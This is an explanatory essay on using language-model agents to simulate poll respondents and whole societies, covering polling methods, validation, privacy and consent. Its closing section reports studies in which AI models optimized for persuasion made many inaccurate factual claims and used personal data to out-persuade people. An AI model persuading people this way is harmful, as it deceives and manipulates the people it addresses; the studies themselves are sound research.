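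Berger and colleagues argue more convincingly that pollsters already depend on models to weight respondents, estimate who will vote and fill in missing data. "Today, humans fill out the surveys and computers fill in the gaps," they write, and they expect the roles to reverse. They think anyone uneasy about that future should be about as uneasy about polling now.

### Measuring and predicting

The main objection is that a poll collects new information about what people think, while a simulation derives its answer from information collected earlier. On this view, which Silver Bulletin and many pollsters share, a simulation predicts what a poll would find. The prediction may be good, but it cannot detect changes in public opinion since the information was collected.

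In an experiment, Berger and colleagues asked agents running on GPT-3.5 about American intervention in the war in Ukraine. The liberal agents mostly opposed it and compared it to the Iraq war, while the conservative agents favored it. Real people showed the opposite pattern after Russia's 2022 invasion. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the invasion.

Their remedy is to give each agent the news that a person like it would read. This would give the agents information about the invasion, but the model would still have to predict how liberals and conservatives reacted to it, which is what a poll is meant to measure. When Verasight added news to its agents' prompts, most of their answers got worse.

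Silver makes a related point about young Black men who voted for Trump, a group that pollsters struggle to reach. A model could reasonably estimate their views from past data, but a campaign relying on it would not find out if those views shifted. Silver concludes that cheap AI makes original interviews more valuable, because every campaign can use the same models but only the one that did the interviews has the answers.

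FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls* (2026) adds a statistical objection. FiftyPlusOne publishes polling averages, which work because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. If k polls each have a typical error of s, and the errors have a correlation of r with one another, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k).

If ten polls each have an error of 4 points, their average has an error of 1.3 points if the errors are independent, but 3.6 points if their correlation is 0.8. Simulations are likely to have highly correlated errors because they run on a few similar models that learned from much the same text and often from the same old polls. FiftyPlusOne also warns of a feedback loop. If simulations learn from polls and pollsters use simulations to complete their samples, a mistake can pass back and forth between them, with fewer and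 fewer real answers to correct it.

Some critics would object even to an accurate simulation. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of methods, said that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. She said AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but the point of polling is to ask them. Pew has made this a rule, and Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is*, states that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys".

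Better accuracy would not answer this objection, just as a perfect election forecast would not justify canceling the vote. In its press release, under the heading "A Clear National Mandate", Heartland Forward told politicians that Americans in every region supported the campaign's policies, although the study had not surveyed any of them. Even James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells simulations, told Key that people who want to be effective in a democracy should talk to real people (*It's kind of like magic*, 2026).

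The objection is much weaker in market research. Nobody has a right to be consulted about a shampoo slogan, and a company that misjudges its customers mostly hurts itself. The objection would matter more if a health insurer consulted agents instead of patients when deciding which services to cut.

Many of these critics also have an interest in the outcome. *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, for example, defends surveys of real people and comes from NORC, a research organization that runs its own survey panel. This interest is a reason to check the critics' error figures, but it doesn't affect the logic of their argument about measurement.

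### Is weighting the same thing?

A simple weighted poll calculates

result = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where yᵢ is a person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and wᵢ is that person's weight. If people without a college degree make up 60 percent of the population but only 40 percent of the respondents, each of them gets a weight of 1.5. The pollster's model supplies the weights, and people supply the answers. In a simulation, the model supplies the answers too. If people without degrees turn against a policy, the next poll will pick up at least some of the change with the same weights. The simulation will give the same result as before until somebody feeds it new data.

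Weights can change a poll's results substantially. Morris, who also co-wrote Verasight's tests of digital twins, reweighted his own polls from May to July 2026 using several reasonable assumptions about how many Americans support each party, and the Democratic lead ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points. In one pollster's data from a Wisconsin primary, new weights reduced the error in the margin from about 24 points to about 10.

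Weighting also cannot recover opinions that are missing from the sample. Suppose the people without degrees who answer a poll follow politics more closely than those who don't answer. Giving these respondents more weight increases the influence of an unusual group. Morris cites a Pew study in which the best adjustment method removed only about 30 percent of the original bias.

Berger and colleagues are therefore right that polls depend on models and can be badly wrong. But even a biased poll measures opinion and can still show it changing, just as a thermometer that reads three degrees too high still shows that the day is getting warmer. A simulation cannot detect changes in opinion that happened after its data were collected.

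Some methods fall in between. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, fits a statistical model to real survey answers and uses it to estimate the opinions of every type of person, including types with few or no respondents. It then combines the estimates in proportion to census counts. Silver Bulletin also leaves MRP results out of its polling averages, so it applies its objection consistently in this case. Simile's agents are also an intermediate case, because each one contains a real person's answers, but to other questions and from an earlier date.

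In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) raises a difficulty for both sides. A forecast can be right or wrong about the number of ballots cast for a candidate, but the share of people who "would" vote for the candidate today is much harder to pin down. He thinks pollsters could probably predict elections well from their models without any interviews, though the result would not be a measurement. Such a prediction may be good enough for a customer who only wants to know who will win, but finding out what people think now requires asking some of them.

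### Trying out questions

The least controversial use of agents is to test a questionnaire before anyone answers it. Rothschild and colleagues describe having a model fill in a draft many times, sometimes as different kinds of people, to find ambiguous wording, questions that take too long and instructions that send respondents to the wrong page. Mistakes at this stage do little harm, because real people still answer the final version.

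Agents are probably better at finding a broken instruction than a confusing question. Models tend to give too few "don't know" answers, so an agent may readily answer a question that would confuse a person. A few interviews with real people would still be worthwhile.

### Combining people and agents

Agents can also make a small survey more precise. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Key that there is a well-established way to combine real and simulated respondents and that it is "kind of like magic". One such method is prediction-powered inference.

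Suppose a company has agents of 10,000 people who represent the population. It picks 500 of those people at random and asks them a new yes-or-no question. It also puts the question to all 10,000 agents. The estimate is

people's result + λ × (all agents' result − result for the 500 people's agents),

where λ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much influence the agents have.

If 50 percent of the 500 people say yes, but 57 percent of their agents do, the agents are biased by 7 points. Among all 10,000 agents, 59 percent say yes. The difference between 59 and 57 suggests that, by chance, the 500 people include slightly too few who would say yes. With λ at 0.4, the estimate rises from 50 to 50.8 percent. On average, the agents' bias does not affect the estimate, because both agent percentages include it and it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

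The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the agents' answers and those of the people they simulate. With the best choice of λ and a large enough bank of agents, n interviews are about as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) interviews without agents. The table applies this formula to 500 interviews on a question that divides people evenly, assuming that the agents' mistakes fall equally on both sides.

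| Agents that match their person | Correlation | Interviews that 500 are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents used | – | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 521 | 4.3 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 595 | 4.0 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 781 | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,389 | 2.6 points |

At a correlation of 0.2, the average in the Columbia-led study of digital twins, the agents add the equivalent of only 21 interviews. If agents are right 70 percent of the time, setting λ to 1 would give them too much influence and make the estimate less precise than ignoring them. Agents have to be very good before this method saves much money, but even bad agents can't bias the result.

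The estimate requires the 500 people to be a fair sample of the 10,000. If the people who agree to answer differ from those who refuse, the estimate will be wrong in the same way an ordinary poll would be.

Adding agents to a survey as if they were extra people offers no such protection. In March 2026, the Public Sentiment Institute, a small polling firm, combined 373 real respondents with 114 agents, according to Silver Bulletin. Under the formula for a random sample, this appears to reduce the margin of error from 5.1 to 4.4 points, although the firm had not interviewed any more people. If the agents were biased by 7 points, they would shift the combined result by 1.6 points. Silver Bulletin reported that even a cofounder of Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, did not find the approach very defensible.

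Berger and colleagues propose another mixture, in which agents answer most questions and people answer those on which the agents are uncertain. This would work only if models could detect when they were likely to be wrong. But agents can all give the same answer to a question that divides people, as happened with Verasight's question about the value of a degree. A system that turned to people only when agents disagreed or were uncertain would have left that question to the agents.

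FiftyPlusOne excludes all mixed designs from its averages. This is stricter than its argument about measurement requires, since in prediction-powered inference people's answers still determine the result. But a site that collects hundreds of polls can't easily check how each firm combined its data, and a simple rule is easier to enforce.

### Disclosure rules

AAPOR's members changed their code of ethics in June 2026 to deal with simulated respondents. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now defines participants and respondents as human beings, and states that researchers should not call data created by AI a "poll" or "survey". Anyone who includes simulated cases in a study of public opinion must identify them, explain how they were generated and report how many humans answered. If a sample mixes people and agents, the description must make clear that the sample was not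 entirely human. Researchers must also disclose what tasks AI performed and how people checked its work.

Under these standards, Heartland Forward could not have called its document a poll or its agents respondents, but the document came out three months before the change. The rule about the number of humans would be particularly useful to Simile's customers, because the code also covers results given to private clients. CVS's public accounts, for instance, don't make clear how many real patients its agents represent.

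The code doesn't require a simulation to be accurate, or even to be compared with real answers. A firm that did no checking could comply by saying so. AAPOR is a professional association with no legal power over a startup or a think tank. In a summary of the changes, AAPOR (2026) explains that it will no longer wait five years between reviews of the code, because AI is changing too quickly.

Labeling simulated results in a methodology note also isn't enough if the label is left out of the headline. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organization that had admitted to inventing polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, several polling sites and a political candidate had already shared the numbers. Those figures were fabricated, not simulated, but a journalist who doesn't check whether anyone answered the questions won't catch either kind.

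## Simulating a whole society

Simile eventually wants its agents to interact on a vast scale. Dina reported in July 2026 that Simile's goal is to model all eight billion people on earth. In its launch statement, the company looked forward to simulating "trillions of interacting decisions across individuals, organizations, cultures, and states".

Park told Sequoia Capital that economists had asked him when bank runs happen, whether a simulation could show how countries might cooperate on climate change, and how to recognize a democracy about to collapse. Today's simulations are quick to run, but he imagines future ones that cost $100 million and take months. He calls the goal a "CERN of human society", after the European particle physics laboratory.

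### Schelling's model

Social scientists have simulated societies for decades using agents that follow very simple rules, a method called agent-based modeling. A famous example is the neighborhood model in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which Schelling used to study how much segregation could result from individual choices about where to live.

In the simplest version, 70 people of two kinds, + and 0, live along a line in random order. Each person's neighbors are the four people on either side. Anyone who has fewer than half of their neighbors in common with their own kind moves to the nearest spot where at least half are. The left end of Schelling's line looked like this:

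0 **+** 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 +

The + in second place has only five neighbors, because it is near the end, and only one of them is another +. It moves right, past six people, and stops at the first spot that satisfies it:

0 0 0 0 + + 0 **+** + 0 0 +

Four of its eight neighbors are now +. The move also changes both the old and new neighborhoods, so some people who were content may now want to move, and others may no longer need to.

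At the start, 26 of the 70 people were discontented. After two rounds of moves, everyone was satisfied and the line consisted of six solid blocks. On average, 81.5 percent of a person's neighbors were of the same kind, although nobody had asked for more than half. A line that alternated between + and 0 would also have satisfied everyone. Schelling concluded that a collective pattern usually doesn't reveal the motives of the people who produced it.

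He got similar results on a checkerboard and suggested that readers try it themselves with pennies and nickels. Anyone can change the rule and see what difference it makes. But even a clear model of how something could happen doesn't establish that it happened that way. Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination and differences in income. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but irrelevant to the origins of racial segregation in America.

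### What language models add

In Schelling's model, people decide whether to move based only on what kind of neighbors they have. An agent running on a language model could also consider the rent, the schools and a quarrel with the landlord, and it could talk a friend into moving too. Researchers don't have to write a rule for each of these, so they can simulate situations for which they don't know the right rules.

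The disadvantage is that nobody can read the rules the agents follow, because the rules are spread across billions of parameters. An agent can give a reason for moving, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice.

Details that shouldn't matter can also change the result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other. The agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the prompt described their persona plainly, but only 23.0 percent of the time when it presented a matching persona in a more descriptive style. A researcher who tried only one version could have concluded that such people nearly always cooperate or that they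 rarely do, depending on the version.

### When one agent's error is another's input

In a simulated survey, an agent's wrong answer affects the total once, but when agents interact, other agents respond to it, and still others respond to those responses.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors. One withdraws their money no matter what, another withdraws after one person has, another after two people have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. Everyone withdraws. Now suppose a simulation gets 99 of the depositors right, but the agent who should react to one withdrawal waits for two. The first depositor withdraws, nobody follows, and the simulated bank survives. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same numbers to explain riots. The distributions of real and simulated tipping points differ by a total variation distance (TVD) of only 0.01, far below the 0.15 that Simile considers strong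 evidence. An error small enough to meet a standard that works for surveys can therefore change the outcome of an interaction.

Interaction can enlarge or reduce errors, depending on the model. Ye and colleagues also had their agents play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. The change in wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these strategies, compared with 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2, so there is no standard correction that a simulator could apply.

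### Simulations that converge and diverge

Sonya Huang asked Park in the Sequoia Capital interview whether errors accumulate when agents talk to one another. He answered that it depends on the question. Some simulations converge, ending up in roughly the same place despite small errors. His example is a social network, where a few people always end up with far more connections than everyone else. Other simulations diverge, and a small change early on can lead to a very different outcome. His examples are an election and the outbreak of the First World War.

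Schelling found that changing the order of moves in his checkerboard model of segregation greatly changed where people ended up, but hardly changed how segregated the board looked. So the model could predict that separate neighborhoods would form, but not which side of town each group would live on.

For questions that diverge, Park suggests running the simulation 100 times and counting how often each outcome occurs. If a simulated bank fails in 70 of 100 runs, the 95 percent margin of error is 9 percentage points. Park would estimate the uncertainty by resampling the runs, which gives about the same answer. Counting outcomes across many runs would improve on common practice. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes much of the field for presenting a few selected runs as evidence of realism. Seeing several possible outcomes could also help people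 prepare for them.

But extra runs, like extra agents in a survey, reduce random error but not bias. In the example of the 100 depositors, the simulation with one faulty agent would give the same wrong result every time, so Park's method would yield complete confidence that the bank was safe. Convergence can mislead in the same way. If agents agree with one another too readily, as Smallville's 25 agents did, every run may end in a consensus that real people would never reach.

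A stricter test would change the wording of the prompts, the underlying model and the design of the agents' memory, as well as the random choices. If the result stays the same, it is at least not an accident of one setup. Ye and colleagues recommend such tests but point out that a robust result can still fail to match human behavior. Repeating the simulations Park imagines would also be expensive, since 100 runs at $100 million each would cost $10 billion.

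### What eight billion agents would cost

The interviews behind the Stanford agents averaged 6,491 words, or about 8,600 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. To put one question to eight billion agents with interviews of that length, a model would have to read

8 billion × 8,600 ≈ 69 trillion tokens.

Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 at $1 per million input tokens. At that rate, one question would cost about $69 million, not counting the cost of generating the answers, and a larger model would cost several times as much. A trillion decisions, each requiring the model to read one interview, would cost $8.6 billion. Providers discount text that a model has just processed, but interacting agents would also have to read their memories and what others had said to them.

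Collecting the data would cost far more than using it. The Stanford participants received $60 each for the interview and first round of surveys, and paying everyone on earth that much would cost $480 billion. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and many of them are too young to be interviewed.

Simile can shorten the interviews and the prompts. A 500-token summary of each person would reduce the input to 4 trillion tokens and the cost to about $4 million per question. In the Stanford study, summarizing the interviews lowered accuracy on survey questions by less than a percentage point. But a summary that preserves someone's politics may omit details that could matter when simulating a society, such as a friend who works at a bank.

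Interviewing only a sample would save much more. A million interviews would cost $60 million, and each agent would represent 8,000 people. That is more than enough to estimate what share of the world holds some opinion. It is less suitable for simulating a panic, because the 8,000 people represented by each agent would all react at the same moment. The sample would also provide little information about who knows whom. Two people picked at random from the world have almost certainly never met, so the simulation would need made-up friendships for a rumor to spread through.

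Simulations can also use language models for only some decisions and ordinary rules for everything else, such as how money moves between accounts. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as promising because researchers can inspect the rules. It also warns of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulation of the surroundings makes untested behavior look more credible than it is.

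### The largest attempts so far

Two projects from 2026 have created populations on roughly the scale that Simile wants, but neither has simulated a society of that size.

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion personas, slightly more than the number of people alive. Each persona is a list of characteristics drawn from 1,290 categories, such as age, risk tolerance and hobbies. A program generates most personas one characteristic at a time, using statistics on how characteristics go together. For example, it uses a persona's first language and region when choosing how well they speak English. Other personas come from sources such as Wikipedia biographies and Amazon reviews.

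A persona becomes an agent only when someone runs it on a model. The researchers ran 18,189 trials, about two for every million personas. In each trial, one agent answered a survey or tried a chatbot, website or app. The agents never interacted with each other, and the paper describes simulating a society as a deliberate non-goal.

In the main test of behavior, a language model judged that agents followed their assigned traits in 366 of 400 trials (91.5 percent). For instance, agents used emoji when their personas liked them and left them out otherwise. This shows that the agents follow instructions, but not that they behave like people with those traits. Results also varied widely by model, with the share of agents choosing a paid plan ranging from 23.2 to 93.9 percent across three models given the same personas and product page. Li and colleagues advise treating such results as hypotheses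 to test on people.

*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a framework with 500 million artificial households based on survey data about income, spending, debts and attitudes. In its largest run, 12 million households each decided whether to postpone a large purchase or borrow for half or all of it, once with a limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000. A small model trained on financial survey answers made all 24 million choices in under four hours on 14 graphics processors. Ordinary accounting software then calculated each household's finances for a year. The paper describes no contact between households, so one family's purchase could not influence its neighbors.

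*S2-MAS* includes more comparisons with real people than *MatrAIx*. On survey questions held back from training, its model gave the real answer 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for always giving the most common answer. In a matched sample, it beat the much larger GPT-6-Astra by about 5 points, which gives some support to Park's case for specialized models.

The simulated choices were less convincing. All 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over postponed the purchase under both limits. In a smaller test, raising the limit by half increased average spending by about 17,100 yuan with English prompts and by 1,200 yuan with Chinese ones.

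The researchers also checked their models against a past event, China's 2018 cut in income tax, using the recorded spending of 1,060 households. The best model's forecasts of annual spending were off by an average of 51,312 yuan, only 2 percent better than assuming that each household would spend what it had spent before. Two thirds of each forecast came from that earlier spending, since the model simulated only the last four months of the year. Over those months the tax cut gave the average household about 221 yuan, but the model got the effect backward and predicted that households would respond by spending 904 yuan less.

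### Agents compared with real groups

The closest comparison between interacting agents and people uses far smaller groups. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used agents to repeat an earlier experiment in which people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in two networks. One network was a regular grid of 625 players, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbors each. The researchers tried nine models on the grid and continued with the one whose overall cooperation was closest to the people's.

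| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, grid | 37% | 29% |
| Spread between players, grid | 17 points | 7 points |
| Average cooperation, uneven network | 41% | 31% |
| Spread between players, uneven network | 16 points | 15 points |

Like people, the agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then leveled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. But on the grid, the agents were much more alike than people were. They also responded differently than people did to their neighbors' latest choices. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made some of the results more realistic but did not correct these responses.

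This is Schelling's point in reverse. A realistic total doesn't show that the agents follow realistic rules, because different individual rules can produce similar totals. This matters when someone uses the simulation to test a change, such as a higher reward for cooperating, because agents with the wrong rules may react differently from people. Choosing the best of nine models by its total also made a good match on that measure more likely.

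Other results are more favorable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes an experiment in which people led teams of AI agents and, separately, teams of humans. How well someone led the agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect on human teams. Agents can therefore be realistic enough to help identify good leaders, a much narrower task than forecasting what a group will do. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), interacting agents reproduced well-known patterns of cultural change, though the model's training data may have described those patterns. An experiment with 120 people supported another of the paper's findings.

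Such checks are rare for a field of this size. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on March 31 returned 4,200 results from 2026 alone, and argues that testing standards have not kept up. Taillandier and colleagues think language-model agents are already useful in games and for exploring ideas, but call precise forecasts "methodologically unsupported". They leave open whether better models could change that.

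### Checking a forecast of something that happens once

Suppose a simulation gives a bank a 70 percent chance of failing, and the bank survives. The forecast could still be right, since it gave the bank a 30 percent chance of surviving. The usual way to check is to collect many forecasts and see whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Even if they do, a test needs about 47 independent events to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the forecasts beat a coin flip. A weather forecaster can collect that many in a few months. Democracies collapse far less often, and the collapses may not be independent, because one can help cause another.

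Past events provide more cases, but a language model has probably read how they ended. *S2-MAS* tested how much this knowledge matters by giving its models statistics about spending after the tax cut. One model changed its choices in 57 of 128 comparisons and another in 38.

A better approach is to test the many smaller predictions a simulation makes along the way. A simulated bank run also predicts how many depositors will withdraw on the first day, which of them will leave first and what rumors they will have heard. Several of these predictions could be wrong even if the bank fails as predicted. The forecaster would have to record them in advance, as Imam did for the metro closure.

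### Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a forecast can change the event itself. Suppose 10 percent of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point. If the forecast is f percent, the share who withdraw is

10 + 0.5f.

A forecast that 10 percent will withdraw would be accurate if it stayed secret, but publishing it would lead 15 percent to withdraw. A published forecast of 20 percent would be accurate, because it would lead exactly 20 percent to withdraw.

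In a panic, more than one forecast could come true. A forecast that 5 percent of people will withdraw their money might reassure the rest enough that only 5 percent do, while a forecast of 90 percent might frighten 90 percent into withdrawing. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy is no reason to publish one rather than the other. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a democracy will collapse might bring out the voters who save it. The forecast would then look wrong, even though it may have been right about what would have happened if it had not been published.

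Schelling avoided this problem by having people respond only to their current neighbors, without anticipating anyone's next move. Simile could show its agents the forecast, run the simulation again and repeat until the forecast matched the result. That would work only if the agents reacted to news as people do, but adding news to the prompts made most answers less accurate in Verasight's tests.

A forecast sealed until after the event is easier to check, but no one can use it in the meantime. If someone acts on a forecast and the predicted event doesn't happen, it's hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the action worked. CVS could find out by acting in randomly chosen stores and comparing them with the others, but a government trying to stop a national bank run has no second country for comparison.

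## Consent, privacy and manipulation

Building an agent of a real person usually requires a good deal of information from that person. The 1,052 participants in the Stanford study received $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and $30 for the second round, plus up to $10 each time based on their play in the money games. They agreed that researchers would use their data to build models of how they might behave, and that other academics might use the models too.

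Park and colleagues spent more than six months settling these terms with the university's ethics board. Participants can withdraw at any time and can ask for their data to be deleted, and the researchers will try to honor such requests for 25 years after the study. Stanford holds the interviews and the agents, has not released either to the public and rules out commercial use. The researchers originally planned to let approved academics ask individual agents their own questions. They warned that even this could expose a participant, because someone who asks enough probing questions may work out whom the agent represents.

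The policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds that someone could manipulate an agent's answers and attribute a defamatory statement to the real person. It suggests logging every use, so that participants could see what their agents were doing and withdraw permission. It isn't clear whether this log exists, because the brief describes it as a proposal, while Stanford HAI reported that the team had established one.

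### Why a life story is hard to make anonymous

The researchers replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, but the interview also asked for their birthdays, their education and the address where they lived at 16, which could help identify them.

Suppose a participant mentions that she is a dentist born in New Hampshire. The United States has roughly 200,000 dentists. If 0.4 percent were born in New Hampshire, that leaves 800 people. Her year of birth reduces this to about 20, and her full birthday almost certainly leaves only her. A two-hour interview contains dozens of such details, and many also appear in public records or on social media.

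The script also included questions about other people in the participant's household, such as what job and education a spouse had. Those people had not agreed to take part, and a participant's consent can't really cover them.

Removing every identifying detail would also remove much of what makes an agent resemble its person. But summaries of the Stanford transcripts worked almost as well as the full text, so a company could probably leave out birthdays and street addresses. Even without those details, the dentist's summary would fit very few people.

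### What Simile's participants are told

Simile does not appear to have published the terms it offers the people its commercial agents simulate. On its website, the company advertises access to "hard to engage groups" but does not explain what members of these groups earn, how many clients can question their agents or how they can have an agent deleted. Marlar and Ritter also left these points out of their account of Gallup's interviews, though they acknowledged that the technology could erode public trust. Participants may well have signed detailed consent forms that neither company has made public.

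The origin of Simile's first model is uncertain. The Star reported that the company built it from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people, which sounds very much like the Stanford study, but Park and colleagues state that nobody has used the Stanford interviews commercially. Either the newspaper confused the research with the product, or Simile conducted its own, similar interviews.

Park told Stanford HAI that an agent, like genomic data, should belong to the person it portrays, who should be able to remove it "from all contexts where it is functioning". If Simile applied that standard to its own product, participants could see records of which clients had questioned their agents. Simile could use the same records to pay participants for each use, instead of paying once for an interview that it can reuse indefinitely.

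Deleting a person's agent is easy when it is a general-purpose model with a transcript in its prompt, because the company only has to delete the transcript. It is much harder if the company has also fine-tuned a model on the person's answers. That training slightly changes parameters the model uses for everyone, and the only sure way to remove the answers' influence is to retrain the model without them. A consent form should therefore tell people whether their answers will be used in a prompt, for training, or both.

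### Using customers' own records

Interviews may become a small part of Simile's data if it also trains on its clients' records, such as those of CVS's 90 million customers. People who joined a loyalty program for discounts probably didn't expect their records to be used to build agents. Park told Sequoia Capital that such training would have to happen "in a responsible and ethical way" but did not say whether CVS would ask its customers first.

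The main US law on medical records, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to pharmacies, clinics and health insurers. CVS can analyze prescriptions to run and improve its own health services without asking each patient. It generally needs patients' written permission to sell their records or use them for marketing, though not for refill reminders on a current prescription. A vendor that handles patient records for CVS must sign a contract limiting what it does with them, so Simile couldn't simply use those records to improve a model it sells to other clients.

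HIPAA no longer applies once a company has properly de-identified the records. The company can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and full dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Long purchase and prescription histories can be as distinctive as a life story, so it would not be easy for an expert to establish that the risk is that small.

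HIPAA also generally doesn't cover what people tell a market research company directly. A panel member who describes their depression to Simile's AI interviewer may have less legal protection than a patient who tells a pharmacist the same thing. Some states have begun to protect this information. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, restricts the collection of health information by companies that HIPAA doesn't cover.

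The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. It covers foreign companies that monitor the behavior of people in the EU, and its definition of profiling includes automated predictions of a person's health, preferences or behavior, which comes close to describing what an agent does. The GDPR matters more for Simile's work abroad than for CVS, whose customers are mostly American. The Star reported that Simile has added data from a few million people around the world.

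Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and cannot freely reuse data it collected for another purpose. It usually needs explicit consent to use information about health, religion or political opinions. People can demand a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and stop a company from using it for direct marketing. These obligations still apply when a company replaces names with codes, as long as it can match the codes to people.

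### Answers that nobody gave

Deleting sensitive answers only partly protects privacy, because agents are built to answer questions that their participants have not. Park and colleagues instructed their AI interviewer to change the subject if a participant explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons, but they had the agents answer every survey question. If a participant declined to discuss a subject, their agent would still answer questions about it.

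The model infers what people haven't said by combining clues. Someone might never mention their politics but talk about their church, their town and their opinion of the police, each of which makes some political views more likely than others. Better models can infer more from the same clues, as the Stanford agents did after the switch to Claude Opus 5.5. The consent form warned participants that models might become "increasingly powerful over time", but nobody in 2024 could have told them what a model would be able to infer from their words in 2034.

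Wrong inferences can hurt people too. Suppose an insurer builds agents to simulate 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have secretly stopped taking their medicine. The agents for 40 of those 50 say they have stopped, but so do the agents for 95 of the other 950. The insurer has then uncovered 40 people's secret and wrongly suspects 95 others, so only about 30 percent of its suspicions are correct.

Simile mostly sells results for groups, and reporting only group totals would prevent much of this harm. The protection weakens as customers filter down to smaller groups, because results for only four agents reveal a lot about each of them. A minimum group size would help, but Simile does not appear to have announced one.

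European law already treats some inferences as sensitive data. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled on a Lithuanian requirement to publish the names of officials' partners, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. The court held that information indirectly revealing a sensitive fact must get the same protection as the fact itself.

The pressure to collect revealing data will probably grow, because more accurate agents may require it. Interviews did little to predict what people did with real money, and Park and colleagues suggest adding records of observed behavior. They cite research that Park and Bernstein co-wrote on predicting people's behavior from their everyday computer use, recorded with their consent. According to Gizmodo, Simile already adds data on behavior and consumer habits to its interviews.

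### Choosing the most persuasive message

A model that predicts reactions also lets its owner search for the message that produces the strongest reaction. A campaign can have a language model write 1,000 versions of an advertisement, show each to a set of agents and send real people only the winner. The campaign can then repeat the process with variations on the winner.

CVS might use the same method to find the clearest explanation of how to take a medicine, which would not be manipulation. It becomes manipulation when the winning message works by deceiving people or exploiting a fear. Scoring only the reaction to a message does not reveal whether it works this way.

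The benefit of the search depends on the number of messages and on how well the simulation ranks them. If the real effects follow a bell curve, the expected effect of the winner is about

average effect + r × s × m,

where r is the correlation between the predicted and real effects, s is the standard deviation of the real effects, and m is the expected maximum of that many random draws from a standard bell curve. For 10, 100 and 1,000 messages, m is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. The table shows the winner's expected effect when the average message changes 2 percent of people's minds and s is 1 point.

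| Messages tested | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 5.2% |

At a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 1,000 messages raises the effect from 2 to 3.6 percent, or 160,000 more people in an audience of 10 million. Accuracy matters more than volume, since the best of 10 messages at a correlation of 0.5 beats the best of 1,000 at 0.2.

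In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this method on real people. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, in experiments covering 707 political issues. In some conversations, a second model rated at least 12 possible replies by how persuasive it predicted they would be, and the software sent the one rated most persuasive. For open models, this raised the average change in opinion from about 9 to 11 points on a 100-point scale.

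Personalizing the arguments added less than one point on average. The most persuasive setup changed opinions by about 16 points, but around 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less truthful. The researchers had not asked for false claims, so optimizing for persuasion alone is risky even when no one intends to deceive.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger role for personal data. In the experiment, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it did not clearly outperform people. The two studies used different tasks and comparisons, so personal data may make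 AI more persuasive in some conversations and add little in others.

Opinions of political candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. These experiments all measured what paid participants said after an exchange they had agreed to have. Outside these experiments, most people scroll past political messages, and those who change their opinion may still vote the same way.

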